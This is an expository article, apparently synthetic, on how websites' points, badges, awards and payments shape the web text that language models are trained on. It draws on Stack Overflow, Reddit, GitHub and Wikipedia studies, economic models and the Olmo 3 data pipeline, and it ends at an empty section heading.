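# How platform reward schemes shape the web text that language models learn from

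## Reward schemes and training corpora

A reward scheme is a website's set of rules for giving its contributors votes, points, badges, awards or money. Question-and-answer sites, discussion forums and social networks run such schemes. Companies train language models, the programs behind chat assistants, on a collection of text called a corpus, and they take a good deal of that text from these sites. A reward scheme can affect a model by changing what people write and by producing scores that help developers decide which writing to keep.

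Both effects matter to anyone who chooses, weights or judges such text, and they are hard to distinguish using the text alone. An answer may have 200 upvotes because it is correct, or just because it was early or funny.

### Votes, badges and money

On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, readers vote answers up or down. An answer's vote score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the votes also change the writer's reputation, a running total of points. According to *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), an essay on Joel on Software by the site's co-founder Joel Spolsky, an upvote adds ten points and a downvote removes two. Casting a downvote also takes one point from the voter, to discourage abuse. Stack Overflow's help page for its workplace product also lists 15 points for an answer that the asker accepts, and a limit of 200 points a day from votes. Reddit,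 a network of forums with more than 500 million weekly users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience*), has a similar total called karma. Spolsky says karma inspired reputation, and recalls being surprised that a number after a name could feel like a reward.

Points can also earn users privileges. For most of its history, Stack Overflow let people vote up only once they had 15 points and vote down only once they had 125. The site has since lowered this barrier by giving newcomers "free votes" (Stack Overflow, 2025). Its older vote scores therefore record mainly the opinions of people who had already earned points there.

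A badge marks a particular achievement on a contributor's profile. Stack Overflow's Populist badge goes to the writer of a question's highest-scoring answer if that answer has more than double the score of the accepted answer, which must itself score above 10 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Twenty-one people earned the badge in February 2026. Because the badge depends on vote scores, any flaws in the votes also affect the badge. Awards also recognize contributors, but they often come from other users, as Reddit's gold does.

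The social network X pays members of its *Original Content Rewards Program* every two weeks, according to how many paying subscribers saw their posts. A view counts only once per account, and only if it occurs in the home feed with at least half of the post on screen. A post earns nothing if it carries a Community Note, a correction that other users wrote and rated helpful. The programme replaced X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, which closed on September 7, 2026, but "revenue sharing" is still a useful general name for any payment that depends on the views or reactions a post attracts.

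Sites also combine points with money. When Reddit launched its Contributor Program in 2023, Android Authority reported that users could exchange their gold for cash if they had enough of it and enough karma, the site's points.

### From web pages to a corpus

Developers get web text mainly from crawls and site archives. A crawl is a collection of pages saved by a program that follows links from page to page. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes very large crawls that anyone can use. A site archive holds the posts of a single site, often with each post's date, author and vote score in separate fields. Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, has long released such archives. If an archive includes scores, a developer can use them to filter the text, for example by dropping every answer that scored below 3. This is harder with a crawled page, where the score may be lost when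 the menus and buttons are removed, or may remain as a stray number in the text.

Most companies don't disclose the next steps, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them, along with the data, for its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the readable text and used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, non-English pages, very short or very long pages and highly repetitive pages, which left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated passages reduced the total to 9.7 billion.

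The team then sorted the remaining pages by topic and scored them with a quality classifier, a small model that rates documents by their similarity to chosen good examples. Some of these examples were answers from a Reddit forum, so votes can affect the selection even when the crawl contains no vote scores. The team removed low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times, a practice known as upsampling. It then mixed the web pages with academic papers, computer code, mathematical text and encyclopedia articles. Web pages from the crawl made up about 76 percent of the final mix.

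That percentage is a share of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unhelpful" might be one token or two, "un" and "helpful". Developers measure training text in tokens because models read and write in them. The main Olmo 3 mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens.

The pages a crawler can reach also change over time. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that Reddit is hiding more of its content from logged-out visitors to defend against scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. The Olmo 3 crawl data stops at the end of 2024, before that move. A corpus built from later crawls could well contain less Reddit text for reasons unrelated to how Reddit rewards its users.

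### How a model learns from the text

Training begins with predicting the next token. The model receives the opening of a document, such as "To bleed a radiator, turn the", and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for a probability of one tenth. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss slightly, and continues through the corpus.

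Training a model to predict text does not check whether a sentence is true. The model can still favor true statements where many documents agree on them and the errors differ from one another. But when thousands of people repeat a false claim in the same words, learning that claim improves the model's predictions. Models learn style in the same way. If answers in the corpus usually open with a confident verdict, the model learns to predict that kind of opening.

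Developers call this first and longest stage pretraining. Midtraining follows, using the same exercise on a much smaller body of selected text. Other models have rewritten much of that text as problems, worked solutions or quiz questions. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the pretraining total, and a further stage taught the models to handle long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It can include example conversations for the model to imitate, pairs of answers with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program adjusts it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers call these scores "rewards", but they are unrelated to the points or payments that websites give people.

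A text's weight in training depends heavily on the stage at which it enters. Five billion tokens of forum answers would be less than 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix but 5 percent of its midtraining mix. Ettinger and colleagues say they hold back small but valuable sources for midtraining because they may have no visible effect among trillions of tokens.

### Two routes from a reward to a model

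Let L(d) be the model's loss on a document d, and let w(d) be the number of times that document appears in training. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce the sum of w(d) × L(d) over all documents. The value of w(d) is 0 for a document that a filter discards, 1 for a document that appears once, and 7 for a page repeated up to the Olmo 3 limit.

Rewards affect the documents a model learns from when they change what people write. The incentive effect is that the same person writes more, faster or in another style because of the reward. Schemes also have a selection effect, because they attract some contributors and drive others off. Spolsky admits that downvotes have made many people feel unwelcome on Stack Overflow, and whatever those people would have written is missing from every corpus.

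Rewards also affect the model through w. Votes produce scores, and developers use these scores, or classifiers trained on high-scoring posts, to decide which texts to drop and which to repeat. This is also a selection effect, but it acts on texts that already exist.

In an invented example, someone asks a home-repair forum that uses Stack Overflow's point rules why their boiler loses pressure every night. A plumber sees the question within minutes. The plumber would normally ask whether the pressure climbs while the heating is on, but asking earns no points and a complete answer might. So the plumber posts five steps for topping up the system with water. The steps work that evening, the asker accepts the answer, and by midnight it has 23 upvotes and 2 downvotes, for a score of 21. The votes are worth 226 points, which the daily cap cuts to 200, and the acceptance adds 15. Two days later,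 a heating engineer explains that the likely cause is a failed expansion vessel, in which case the asker will have to keep topping up the system indefinitely. Few people are still reading, and this better answer ends with a score of 2.

The reward has already turned a diagnosis into instructions for a fix. Now a developer downloads the forum's archive and keeps only answers with a score of 3 or more, which includes the plumber's answer but excludes the engineer's. A second developer works from a crawl, where both answers sit on one page. The quality classifier puts the page in its top tier, so seven copies of both answers enter the corpus. For midtraining, a third developer has a model rewrite the accepted answer as a quiz question, with "top up the system" as the correct option. By then, the vote score and any sign of disagreement are gone. A fourth developer, preparing post-training data,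 pairs the two answers and marks the one with 21 votes as better, which makes the vote a direct instruction about how an assistant should reply.

The example is simple because one vote both influenced the writer and helped select the text, and votes on real sites often do both. Spolsky writes that an upvote moves useful answers to the top and tells the writer that the effort helped someone. But each effect can occur without the other. A plumber who never looks at points still receives a score that a filter will use. Payments on X may change how people post even if no developer uses view counts to choose training text.

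How much rewards change the writing itself is open to dispute. In an essay on Joel on Software, Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky calls gamification, the use of game-like rewards, "a very weak force" that cannot get people to do what doesn't already interest them. This is one founder's judgement, and it concerns points rather than cash. Even if he is right, rewards could still change how a plumber who already wanted to answer a question writes the answer.

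### Evidence, and an order of work

The best evidence on how rewards affect writing comes from field experiments. Researchers, or the platform itself, give a badge, points or a payment to randomly chosen contributors, then compare what they write afterwards with what unrewarded contributors write. Random selection makes the two groups similar at the start, so a later difference is due to the reward. When a site changes its rules for everyone at once, researchers have to compare writing from before and after the change, and they can't easily separate the effect of newcomers attracted by the reward from that of existing contributors who changed their habits.

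The natural starting point for tracing the influence of scores is the published data recipe, a developer's account of which sites were included, which thresholds were applied and what was repeated. A recipe can show that votes shaped a corpus, but not that the model turned out differently as a result. To test that, developers run training experiments, especially ablations, in which they train models that are alike except for one change in the data. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate sources for midtraining by continuing to train a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate plus 5 billion tokens of web text, and comparing it with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Small trials cost less, but their results are less clear. The same team warns that small models may do no better than chance on certain tasks and that the gaps between them can be hard to tell from noise,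 so a trial that finds no difference may be very weak evidence that the data had no effect.

Combining these kinds of evidence does not necessarily show how a reward scheme affects a model. Suppose an experiment shows that a badge makes people write longer answers, and an ablation shows that adding the site's text improves a model. Because the ablation tested all of the site's text, it can't show whether the extra length helped. Testing that would require comparing the effects of answers written with and without the badge.

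It therefore makes sense for a developer to start with the scheme's rules, because they show which behaviour earns something and which, like the plumber's question back, earns nothing. The next step is to estimate from experiments how far people respond, and in what direction. The third is to check whether a high score on the site goes with accuracy or with speed and charm. Only then is it worth tracing where the text and its scores enter a corpus, at which stage and with what weight, and predicting what a model will learn from them. Filtering, weighting and testing come last. A developer who filters first, which is tempting when an archive includes vote scores, will discard answers like the heating engineer's before learning what the votes reward.

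## Working out what a reward scheme pays for

A developer can work out what a scheme rewards by answering four questions. Does the site count posts, words, views or votes? Who judges a contribution, and how soon? Do thresholds, caps or penalties change what one more contribution is worth? What can a contributor do with the points? It also helps to list the useful work that earns nothing. The table in Microsoft's *Reputation points*, a help page for the company's question-and-answer site, makes this easier because it includes many activities worth zero points.

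Stack Overflow's rules are harder to piece together. The figures below come from company announcements, research on the site, Meta Stack Exchange (where users discuss the network's rules), and the help page for Stack Internal, the company's private workplace product. Stack Internal's rules may differ in places from the public site's.

### Stack Overflow's point rules

Stack Overflow awards points mainly for votes. An upvote earns the writer 10 points whether the post is a question or an answer, and whether it took ten minutes or a whole afternoon. One user complains on Meta Stack Exchange that this keeps people in the popular tags (the site's topic labels) while questions in less popular tags go unanswered.

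The value of a vote has also changed. In 2010, Stack Overflow cut a question upvote from 10 points to 5, partly because a few users had built up sizable reputations by asking hundreds or even thousands of questions (*Important Reputation Rule Changes*). It restored the 10 points in 2019 and expected about 2.4 million people to gain points (*We're Rewarding the Question Askers*). Both changes applied to old votes too, so someone whose points all came from 200 question upvotes would have about 1,000 points in an archive from 2015 and about 2,000 in one from 2020, without writing anything new. A filter based on reputation could drop this person's posts from the first archive and keep the same posts from the second.

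Readers judge posts by voting, and the asker can also accept one answer. These judgements often come early. According to *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021), the first answers may arrive in around 21 minutes, and askers typically accept one within a day. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) cites research that found answering quickly, ideally first, to be one of the best ways to collect reputation. Acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker, according to Stack Overflow's own description, quoted in *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019). Askers are also judging answers to a problem they needed help with a day earlier, and they may never switch to a better answer that comes later.

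Other readers may know more, but they can't always spot mistakes. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites earlier work in which scores and accept marks misled users into adopting insecure code. Voters also aren't always independent. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, describe voting rings, groups whose members repeatedly upvote one another. They wrote programs to detect suspicious users and found that Stack Overflow had removed points from around 60 to 80 percent of those flagged.

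The penalties are mild. Each downvote takes only 2 points from the writer, so an answer with one upvote and four downvotes has a score of −3 but leaves its writer 2 points better off. According to Stack Internal's *Reputation and voting* page, reputation starts at 1 and can't fall below it, so a newcomer has no points to lose by guessing. The same page lists accepted answers and bounties as exempt from the daily cap of 200 points. A bounty is 50 to 500 points that a user offers from their own total to attract answers to a question. Once a writer reaches the daily cap, another popular answer earns nothing that day unless the asker accepts it or awards it a bounty.

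At the highest levels, points give users many of the tools that moderators have. A strong profile can also bring job opportunities, according to the IEEE Computer Society, because some people treat reputation as a sign of expertise. It also describes a study of more than 93,000 high-reputation users, which concluded that reputation isn't always a reliable sign of expertise.

An upvote's points may matter more to writers who have few already. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a median reputation of 15 among the question askers it studied. A single upvote raises that reputation by 67 percent, but raises a reputation of 20,000 by only 0.05 percent. If people respond to the relative gain, the scheme will influence newcomers far more than veterans.

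### What it pays to correct an old answer

Suppose a five-year-old answer recommends a function that no longer exists. A reader who notices has several ways to deal with it.

| Action | Points for the person who does it |
|---|---|
| Edit your own answer | 0 |
| Suggest an edit to someone else's answer, with less than 2,000 reputation | 2, if reviewers approve it |
| Edit someone else's answer directly, with 2,000 reputation or more | 0 |
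| Point out the error in a comment | 0 |
| Downvote the answer | −1 |
| Write a new answer | 10 for each upvote |

Users can earn at most 1,000 points in total from suggested edits, according to the FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, so nobody can reach 2,000 by editing alone. Users with 2,000 points can make corrections without review, but they no longer earn points for them. Comments, which *RAG-Reflect* (2026) calls "reputation-neutral", never earn points. A new answer could earn far more than an edit, but it starts with no votes, below an answer that may have been collecting them for years. As Stack Overflow points out, some writers who overtake an outdated accepted answer receive the Populist badge, but only once readers have voted their answers well ahead.

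According to the FAQ, all approved edits also earn the same reward, however large or small, which favors small ones. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) examines 3.9 million suggested edits, of which reviewers had accepted about 84 percent. The researchers read 690 of the rejected edits and found that 53 percent offered little real improvement, while 26 percent would have introduced incorrect or harmful changes. This is consistent with the rule favoring small edits, but it is weak evidence that the points are responsible, because the sample contains only rejected edits and there is no comparison with people who could edit but earned nothing for it.

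### How a reward can reduce checking

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

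A small version of their model applies to a writer on a website. Let t1 be the effort the writer puts into what readers can see, such as speed, length and layout, and let t2 be the effort that goes into checking facts. The cost of this effort to the writer is

(t1² + t2²)/2 + k·t1·t2.

The squares mean that each extra bit of effort is harder than the one before. The number k describes how the two tasks interact. If k is above 0, doing more of one task makes the other harder, perhaps because both have to fit into the same free evening.

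The writer gets a reward of a1 for each unit of visible effort and a2 for each unit of checking. A site that can't observe checking doesn't reward it, but Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that people do some work without pay. Here, a2 represents the writer's own wish to be right.

The writer chooses t1 and t2 to make a1·t1 + a2·t2, minus the cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more effort on either task brings in exactly what it costs:

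a1 = t1 + k·t2

a2 = t2 + k·t1

Solving these two equations gives

t1 = (a1 − k·a2)/(1 − k²)

t2 = (a2 − k·a1)/(1 − k²).

These formulas hold for k between −1 and 1, as long as neither effort comes out negative. If one does, the writer puts nothing into that task, and effort on the other simply equals its own reward. With k = 0.5 and a2 = 1, the results are:

| Reward for visible effort (a1) | Visible effort (t1) | Checking (t2) |
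|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The writers in the first and last rows want equally to be right, but the one in the last row works twice as hard and checks nothing. Below 0.5, the reward has no effect. If points motivate people as weakly as Spolsky believes, some writers may be in that range.

As k approaches 1, the two tasks become interchangeable uses of the same effort, and the writer puts all their effort into whichever pays more. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on this case and show that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no performance pay, even when the employer can measure the other task well.

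The model predicts no harm when k = 0, because checking then equals a2 however much the site rewards visible effort. A writer with plenty of spare time may be close to this case. If k is negative, effort on one task makes the other easier, and the reward increases checking. For example, a programmer who builds a working demonstration to impress readers may find mistakes along the way. With k = −0.5, raising a1 from 0.5 to 1.5 increases checking from 1.67 to 2.33.

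Checking also does not fall if the scheme rewards accuracy itself enough. Under the formula for t2, "enough" means that a2 rises by at least k times as much as a1. In the worked example, a1 rises by 1 between the first row and the third, so a2 would have to rise from 1 to 1.5 to keep checking at 1. Votes can provide this extra reward if readers notice errors and vote accordingly. Readers are more likely to do so when code crashes than when it runs perfectly but exposes a password.

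A site's rules give some idea of a1, but not of k or a2. The model is therefore useful for predicting the direction of an effect, but the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

### Changes in who writes

The multitask model covers a single writer, so it describes an incentive effect. The average quality of a site's text can also fall through a selection effect, even if no one writes worse than before.

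In a hypothetical medical forum, 20 specialists each write five answers a month, and 90 of the 100 answers are correct. When the forum introduces points, the specialists carry on as before, but the points attract 60 enthusiasts who also write five answers each, of which 60 percent are correct. The forum now gets 400 answers a month, 270 of them correct, so its accuracy has dropped from 90 to 67.5 percent.

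A developer who knows who wrote each answer can detect this by comparing the same people's answers before and after the change. The specialists' accuracy is still 90 percent, so the whole drop comes from the new mix of writers. Keeping only the specialists' answers would restore the old accuracy but would lose 180 correct answers a month. If the points had made the specialists careless, removing the newcomers' answers would not fix the specialists' answers.

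The distinction is sometimes less clear. Suppose no newcomers arrive, but the least careful existing members start writing three times as much. Average accuracy falls, even though each person's answers are as good as before. This is still an incentive effect, because the same people have changed how much they write.

On real sites, the mix of writers can change a lot. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) covers ten years of a Stack Exchange site about the Ethereum blockchain. Users with at least 10,000 points wrote 48.5 percent of the accepted answers in 2016, 9.0 percent in 2024 and 23.6 percent in 2025. Long-standing members have had more time to collect points, which probably explains some of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because the median reputation of the people who wrote accepted answers was higher in 2020 than in 2016. These figures don't show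 that the point rules drove anyone away. Amir (2026), in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*, reports on research that links the departure of experts to the arrival of AI.

Selection can also remove weaker contributors. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) model a platform that rewards creators with exposure. They find an "attention cliff": creators below a certain level of ability get no audience, while those just above it get a substantial one. Without an audience or payment, creators below the cliff have no reason to make anything. Small topics are especially at risk of disappearing completely, because only very able creators can attract enough viewers there to be profitable for the platform. Ability in this model means skill at making things viewers value,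 which may not include accuracy. A corpus from such a platform could therefore be more polished and cover fewer subjects without being more accurate.

### Crowding out

So far we have assumed that a2 stays the same when a site introduces a reward. Crowding out is the claim that a2 falls because people who saw contributing as worthwhile for its own sake start to see it as something they do for the reward, and their original wish to contribute weakens.

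If this is true, a reward can do harm even when k = 0 and the two tasks don't compete. If a payment reduces the writer's wish to be right from 1 to 0.7, checking also falls from 1 to 0.7. In the plain multitask model, checking returns to 1 as soon as the payment ends, but if there has been crowding out, it stays at 0.7, at least until the old motivation recovers.

The kind of reward probably matters. Summing up earlier research, Wachs and colleagues write that money tends to crowd out people's own motives, while symbolic recognition can reinforce them. Points might belong with recognition. In an essay on Joel on Software, Spolsky plausibly compares an upvote to a compliment from someone who has enjoyed your cooking, and a compliment could well raise a2.

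The main objection to crowding out is that a reward can increase contributions even if it weakens people's own motives, because its direct effect on effort can be larger. In the earlier case with k = 0.5, if introducing a reward of a1 = 1 reduces a2 from 1 to 0.7, the writer's total effort still rises from 1 to 1.13. Critics can also question the evidence from rewards that end, since people who write less afterwards may be tired, or may have rushed to post everything they had while the reward lasted.

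The objection is strong if the question is how much people write, but weaker for someone choosing training text. In the same example, checking falls from 1 to 0.27, whereas it would have fallen only to 0.67 if people had still wanted to be right as much as before. A count of posts would not show this drop. The experiment by Wachs and colleagues has the same limitation. A random upvote made people more likely to post again, but the main outcomes were whether they asked or answered, not whether their answers were right.

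## How points, badges and awards change what people write

Researchers who study unpaid rewards, including Wachs and colleagues, usually measure volume, which is how much or how often people contribute. Some also measure style, such as length, tone or wording, but they rarely check accuracy, which is whether what people write is true or works. It helps to distinguish these outcomes because a reward that doubles volume may leave accuracy unchanged or, as in the multitask model, lower it.

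A badge can affect people long before they receive it if they know in advance how to earn it, whereas an unexpected award can only affect what they do afterwards.

### Working towards a badge

Stack Overflow's Civic Duty badge goes to anyone who casts 300 votes, and users can see how many they still need. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models how people behave as they approach such a threshold.

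In their model, each user has a preferred mix of actions, such as asking, answering and voting. The mix includes a "life-action", which stands for everything the user does away from the site. Users can depart from their preferred mix to earn a badge sooner, but this has a cost, and after every action there is a small chance that they leave the site for good. With a single badge, the value of a user's position is

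U(a) = V·B(a) + θ·[x1·U(a + e1) + x2·U(a + e2) + …] − [(x1 − p1)² + (x2 − p2)² + …].

Here a is the user's record of actions so far, and a + e1 is that record plus one more action of type 1. B(a) is 1 if the user has earned the badge and 0 otherwise, V is the badge's value to the user at each step after earning it, and θ is the chance that the user stays on the site for another action. The p's are the user's preferred probabilities for each type of action, and the x's are the probabilities the user chooses. The last bracket is the penalty for departing from the preferred mix.

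The solution works backwards from someone who already has the badge. That person has nothing left to work for, so their best choice is x = p. This choice determines the value of having the badge, which determines the best choice for someone one action short of it, then for someone two actions short, and so on.

For example, suppose a user would normally spend 10 percent of their actions on voting and has a 1 percent chance of leaving after each action. The badge rewards voting and is worth 0.1 per step. If we group everything other than voting into one type of action, the formula gives these results:

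| Votes still needed | Chance that the next action is a vote |
|---|---|
| 40 | 11% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0 (badge earned) | 10% |

A badge does little to motivate users who are far from earning it, because they may leave the platform first. Its effect grows as they approach the threshold and disappears once they cross it.

Anderson and colleagues also looked for the badge threshold that would change behaviour most. In one case, a user would take about 100 actions before leaving, only 5 of them of the rewarded type, and the best threshold was 75. Even if this user took only the rewarded action, they would have just a 47 percent chance of lasting 75 actions. A badge can therefore change the behaviour of many people who never earn it, and a developer who studies only badge holders will miss these people.

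To test the model, Anderson and colleagues used Stack Overflow's records from its launch in July 2008 to the end of 2010. They studied the Civic Duty badge and the harder Electorate badge, which requires 600 votes on questions. For each badge, they averaged the daily actions of winners who had been active for at least 60 days both before and after earning it, counting days from the date each person earned it. The kind of voting the badge rewarded rose substantially beforehand, then fell almost immediately to near its usual level. Asking and answering stayed fairly steady, so the extra votes seem to have come mostly from people spending more time on the site. However, people close to the Electorate badge cast fewer votes on answers as they switched to voting on questions.

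This evidence is about how many votes users cast rather than how much they write, since neither badge rewards writing. The badges can still affect a corpus through the scores that developers use to select text. Users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they received the Electorate badge than after it, so a question's score may depend partly on how many people were trying to reach 600 votes when they read it.

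### How averaging can create a false peak

Plotting activity relative to the day each person earned a badge can show a peak on that day even if none of them care about the badge. Suppose someone casts 2 votes on nine days out of ten and 22 votes on the tenth. They average 4 votes a day, but 22 of every 40 votes fall on a busy day, so the vote that earns the badge has a 55 percent chance of falling on one. The expected number of votes on the day of the badge is therefore 0.55 × 22 + 0.45 × 2 = 13, more than three times the average.

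Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, proved the general result. If a user's daily count has mean m and variance v, and each day is independent of the others, then the expected count on the day of the badge approaches

m + v/m

as the threshold becomes large. In the example, the variance is 36, so the formula gives 4 + 36/4 = 13. Someone who casts exactly 4 votes every day has a variance of 0 and no false peak. The more irregular people's habits are, the more misleading the average becomes.

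The false peak doesn't explain everything in the earlier data. If a person's activity on one day doesn't depend on their activity on other days, the false peak affects only the day of the badge, but Anderson and colleagues saw activity build up beforehand. Busy days may come in runs, which would make the days around the badge look busy too. But if a person's habits are stable, this extra activity should be as large after the badge as before it. A sharp fall straight after the badge is therefore better evidence of a real response than the peak is.

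To find out who was really responding to the Electorate badge, Hoernle and colleagues examined the daily votes of 6,916 people who earned it between January 2017 and April 2019, for five weeks before and after they earned it. They fitted three models: one in which nobody responds to the badge, one in which everyone responds equally, and one in which the strength of the response varies by person. When tested on people left out of the fitting, the third model had the lowest average squared error, at 0.126, compared with 0.174 for the equal-response model and 0.179 for the no-response model.

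According to this model, 20.9 percent of the badge winners responded strongly. At their peak they cast about 15 extra question votes a day, and after the badge they almost stopped. Anderson and colleagues' model predicts a smaller drop, with people returning to their old habits. Another 41.8 percent showed no change in their underlying rate, although their average had a small bump around the day of the badge. The remaining 37.3 percent fitted neither description well, perhaps because the model assumes that everyone who responds does so with the same timing. A later journal version, *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites* (2022), reports that roughly 5 to 30 percent of those who achieve the rewards respond to them.

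The team also paid 70 Stack Overflow users to answer a survey. Only 24 percent chose badges as a reason for taking part, while 50 percent chose reputation and 87 percent chose increasing their own knowledge. This fits the model, but some people may not have wanted to admit that badges motivated them because it is unflattering.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled, because the threshold model seems to describe a minority of people quite well, and their large response raises the average for everyone. Even a minority can matter, since holders of the Electorate badge make up 0.18 percent of Stack Overflow's voters but have cast 38.4 percent of its votes. Hoernle and colleagues found a similar pattern among 22,496 winners of Strunk & White, a badge for editing, which, unlike voting, changes the text on the site. They counted edits but did not judge whether the edits improved the text.

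The drop in writing after a badge also makes the badge's effect easy to misjudge. UCLA Anderson Review's *Want To Elicit User-Generated Content?* describes a study of 16,801 users of BoardGameGeek, a site about board games, over ten years, which looked at what people wrote in the three days after receiving a reward. After likes from other users, people wrote more, and their text was longer, politer, more complex and more informative than after rewards from the site, such as badges. After the site's rewards, people wrote less but more promptly. But if badge winners had been working towards a threshold, those three days would include the drop and miss the earlier effort, so a badge that raised someone's total output could appear to have lowered it.

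### Removing a reward from GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, used to show two counters on each user's profile, for their current and longest streaks of consecutive days with at least one contribution. On May 19, 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used the change to study 433,138 programmers and more than 290 million contributions, mostly saved changes to code.

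Long streaks became less common. Among streaks of at least 14 days that began in the first ten weeks of 2016, 4.4 percent lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0 percent for the same weeks in 2017. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only one contribution, the minimum needed to continue a streak, also fell from 36 to 32 percent. Near the end of long streaks, that share had been over 40 percent, which suggests that some people were contributing mainly to keep the counter going.

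The effect on weekend work was much smaller. Among people who had managed a streak of at least 20 days, the share of contributions made at weekends fell from 24.3 to 24.0 percent. When the researchers repeated this analysis with made-up removal dates, no earlier week in 2016 produced as large a drop as the real one. This partly makes up for the lack of a comparison group. Other causes are harder to rule out for the differences between 2016 and 2017, because a whole year had passed.

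Programmers in China kept up their streaks at a similar level after the counters were removed. Moldon and colleagues also followed more than 1,600 people who had signed up for challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up straight after the counters disappeared, but others carried on and then stopped almost exactly at 100 days. A target that people set for themselves can evidently work much like a badge threshold.

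The researchers suspect that contributions made for the sake of a streak were not very productive, but they didn't measure quality. A one-line change may be padding or may fix a serious bug. A code corpus built from individual changes made before May 2016 may contain more of these small contributions, while one built from finished files should show less of the counters' effect.

### Awards that come as a surprise

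Reddit users could buy Gold Awards for each other, so researchers could hand them out at random. In *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2019) bought Gold and gave it anonymously to 905 posts over two months.

The award increased volume a little, raising the probability that people would post again by 6.6 percent. Gold also changed the style of posts by making them longer, but the size of this effect varies between versions of the research. The working paper puts the increase at 39.6 percent. The conference paper, *Peer recognition increases user content generation but reduces content novelty* (2020), puts it at 95.3 percent, with the same 6.6 percent for the probability of posting. The abstract of the published journal article, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, reports longer and more frequent posts without giving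 a figure. It seems safe to conclude that Gold made posts longer, but a developer shouldn't rely on either estimate of how much.

People who received Gold also wrote posts that were more like the one that had won it. An early abstract, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty*, reports this result on three measures of similarity. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare words. Latent Semantic Analysis and Doc2Vec turn each text into a list of numbers, so that two posts can count as similar even if they use different words for the same subject.

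The early versions call the award a "double-edged sword" because people write more but repeat themselves. The published article is more positive. The award had its strongest effects on newer members, whose posts are generally more novel than those of established members, so the community gained more fairly novel posts overall. Both conclusions can be true, because newer members produced a larger share of the writing even as each person's writing became more repetitive. A developer who limits the number of posts per author will avoid much of the repetition and still benefit from the newcomers' posts. The team did not measure whether the posts were accurate.

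*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2016) describes an experiment on the German-language Wikipedia that tested whether an award could persuade newcomers to stay. Gallus worked with respected editors to create the award, called "Edelweiss with Star". Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus drew up a list of promising newcomers and chose 150 of them at random to receive it. To get on the list, newcomers had to have contributed at least twice, at least five days apart, and other editors must not have deleted all their work. The award had no monetary value, and most winners used pseudonyms, so it was unlikely to help their careers.

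In the month after the award, 42 percent of the 1,617 winners in the analysis were active, compared with 35 percent of the 2,390 people who had qualified but not won. The gap was smaller for work on articles, which 36 percent of winners and 32 percent of the others did. Some of the extra activity went into discussion, with 19 percent of winners contributing to Wikipedia's talk pages, compared with 13 percent of the others. The difference in overall activity lasted for a year. In the fourth quarter after the award, 26 percent of winners were active, compared with 23 percent of the others. By the fifth quarter, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

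Gallus chose not to compare total numbers of edits because the award might have encouraged newcomers to follow Wikipedia's advice to collect their changes and save them together. The number of edits could then have fallen while the amount of writing rose. The experiment showed a selection effect, in that the award changed who was still contributing, but it did not measure the quality of the text.

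Gallus also warns against reading too much into a single surprising result. Even after this experiment, the chance that the effect is real would be only 51 percent if one in twenty ideas of this kind were true, and 83 percent if one in five were.

Earlier Wikipedia experiments had less encouraging results for newcomers. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) randomly selected editors from the most productive 1 percent and gave them "barnstars", awards that Wikipedia's editors give one another. The barnstars raised their productivity by 60 percent. In a follow-up experiment in 2014, they found that only highly productive editors did more work after an award, and that less active editors became less likely to stay. According to Gallus, they warned that rewards could be counterproductive for people not yet part of the core community.

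One possible explanation is that the Edelweiss award had an official page and the backing of well-known editors, while a barnstar is a personal gesture from one user to another. A newcomer might see the official award as a welcome but be puzzled by a barnstar from a stranger. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in language, date and type of participant.

### Upvotes and downvotes

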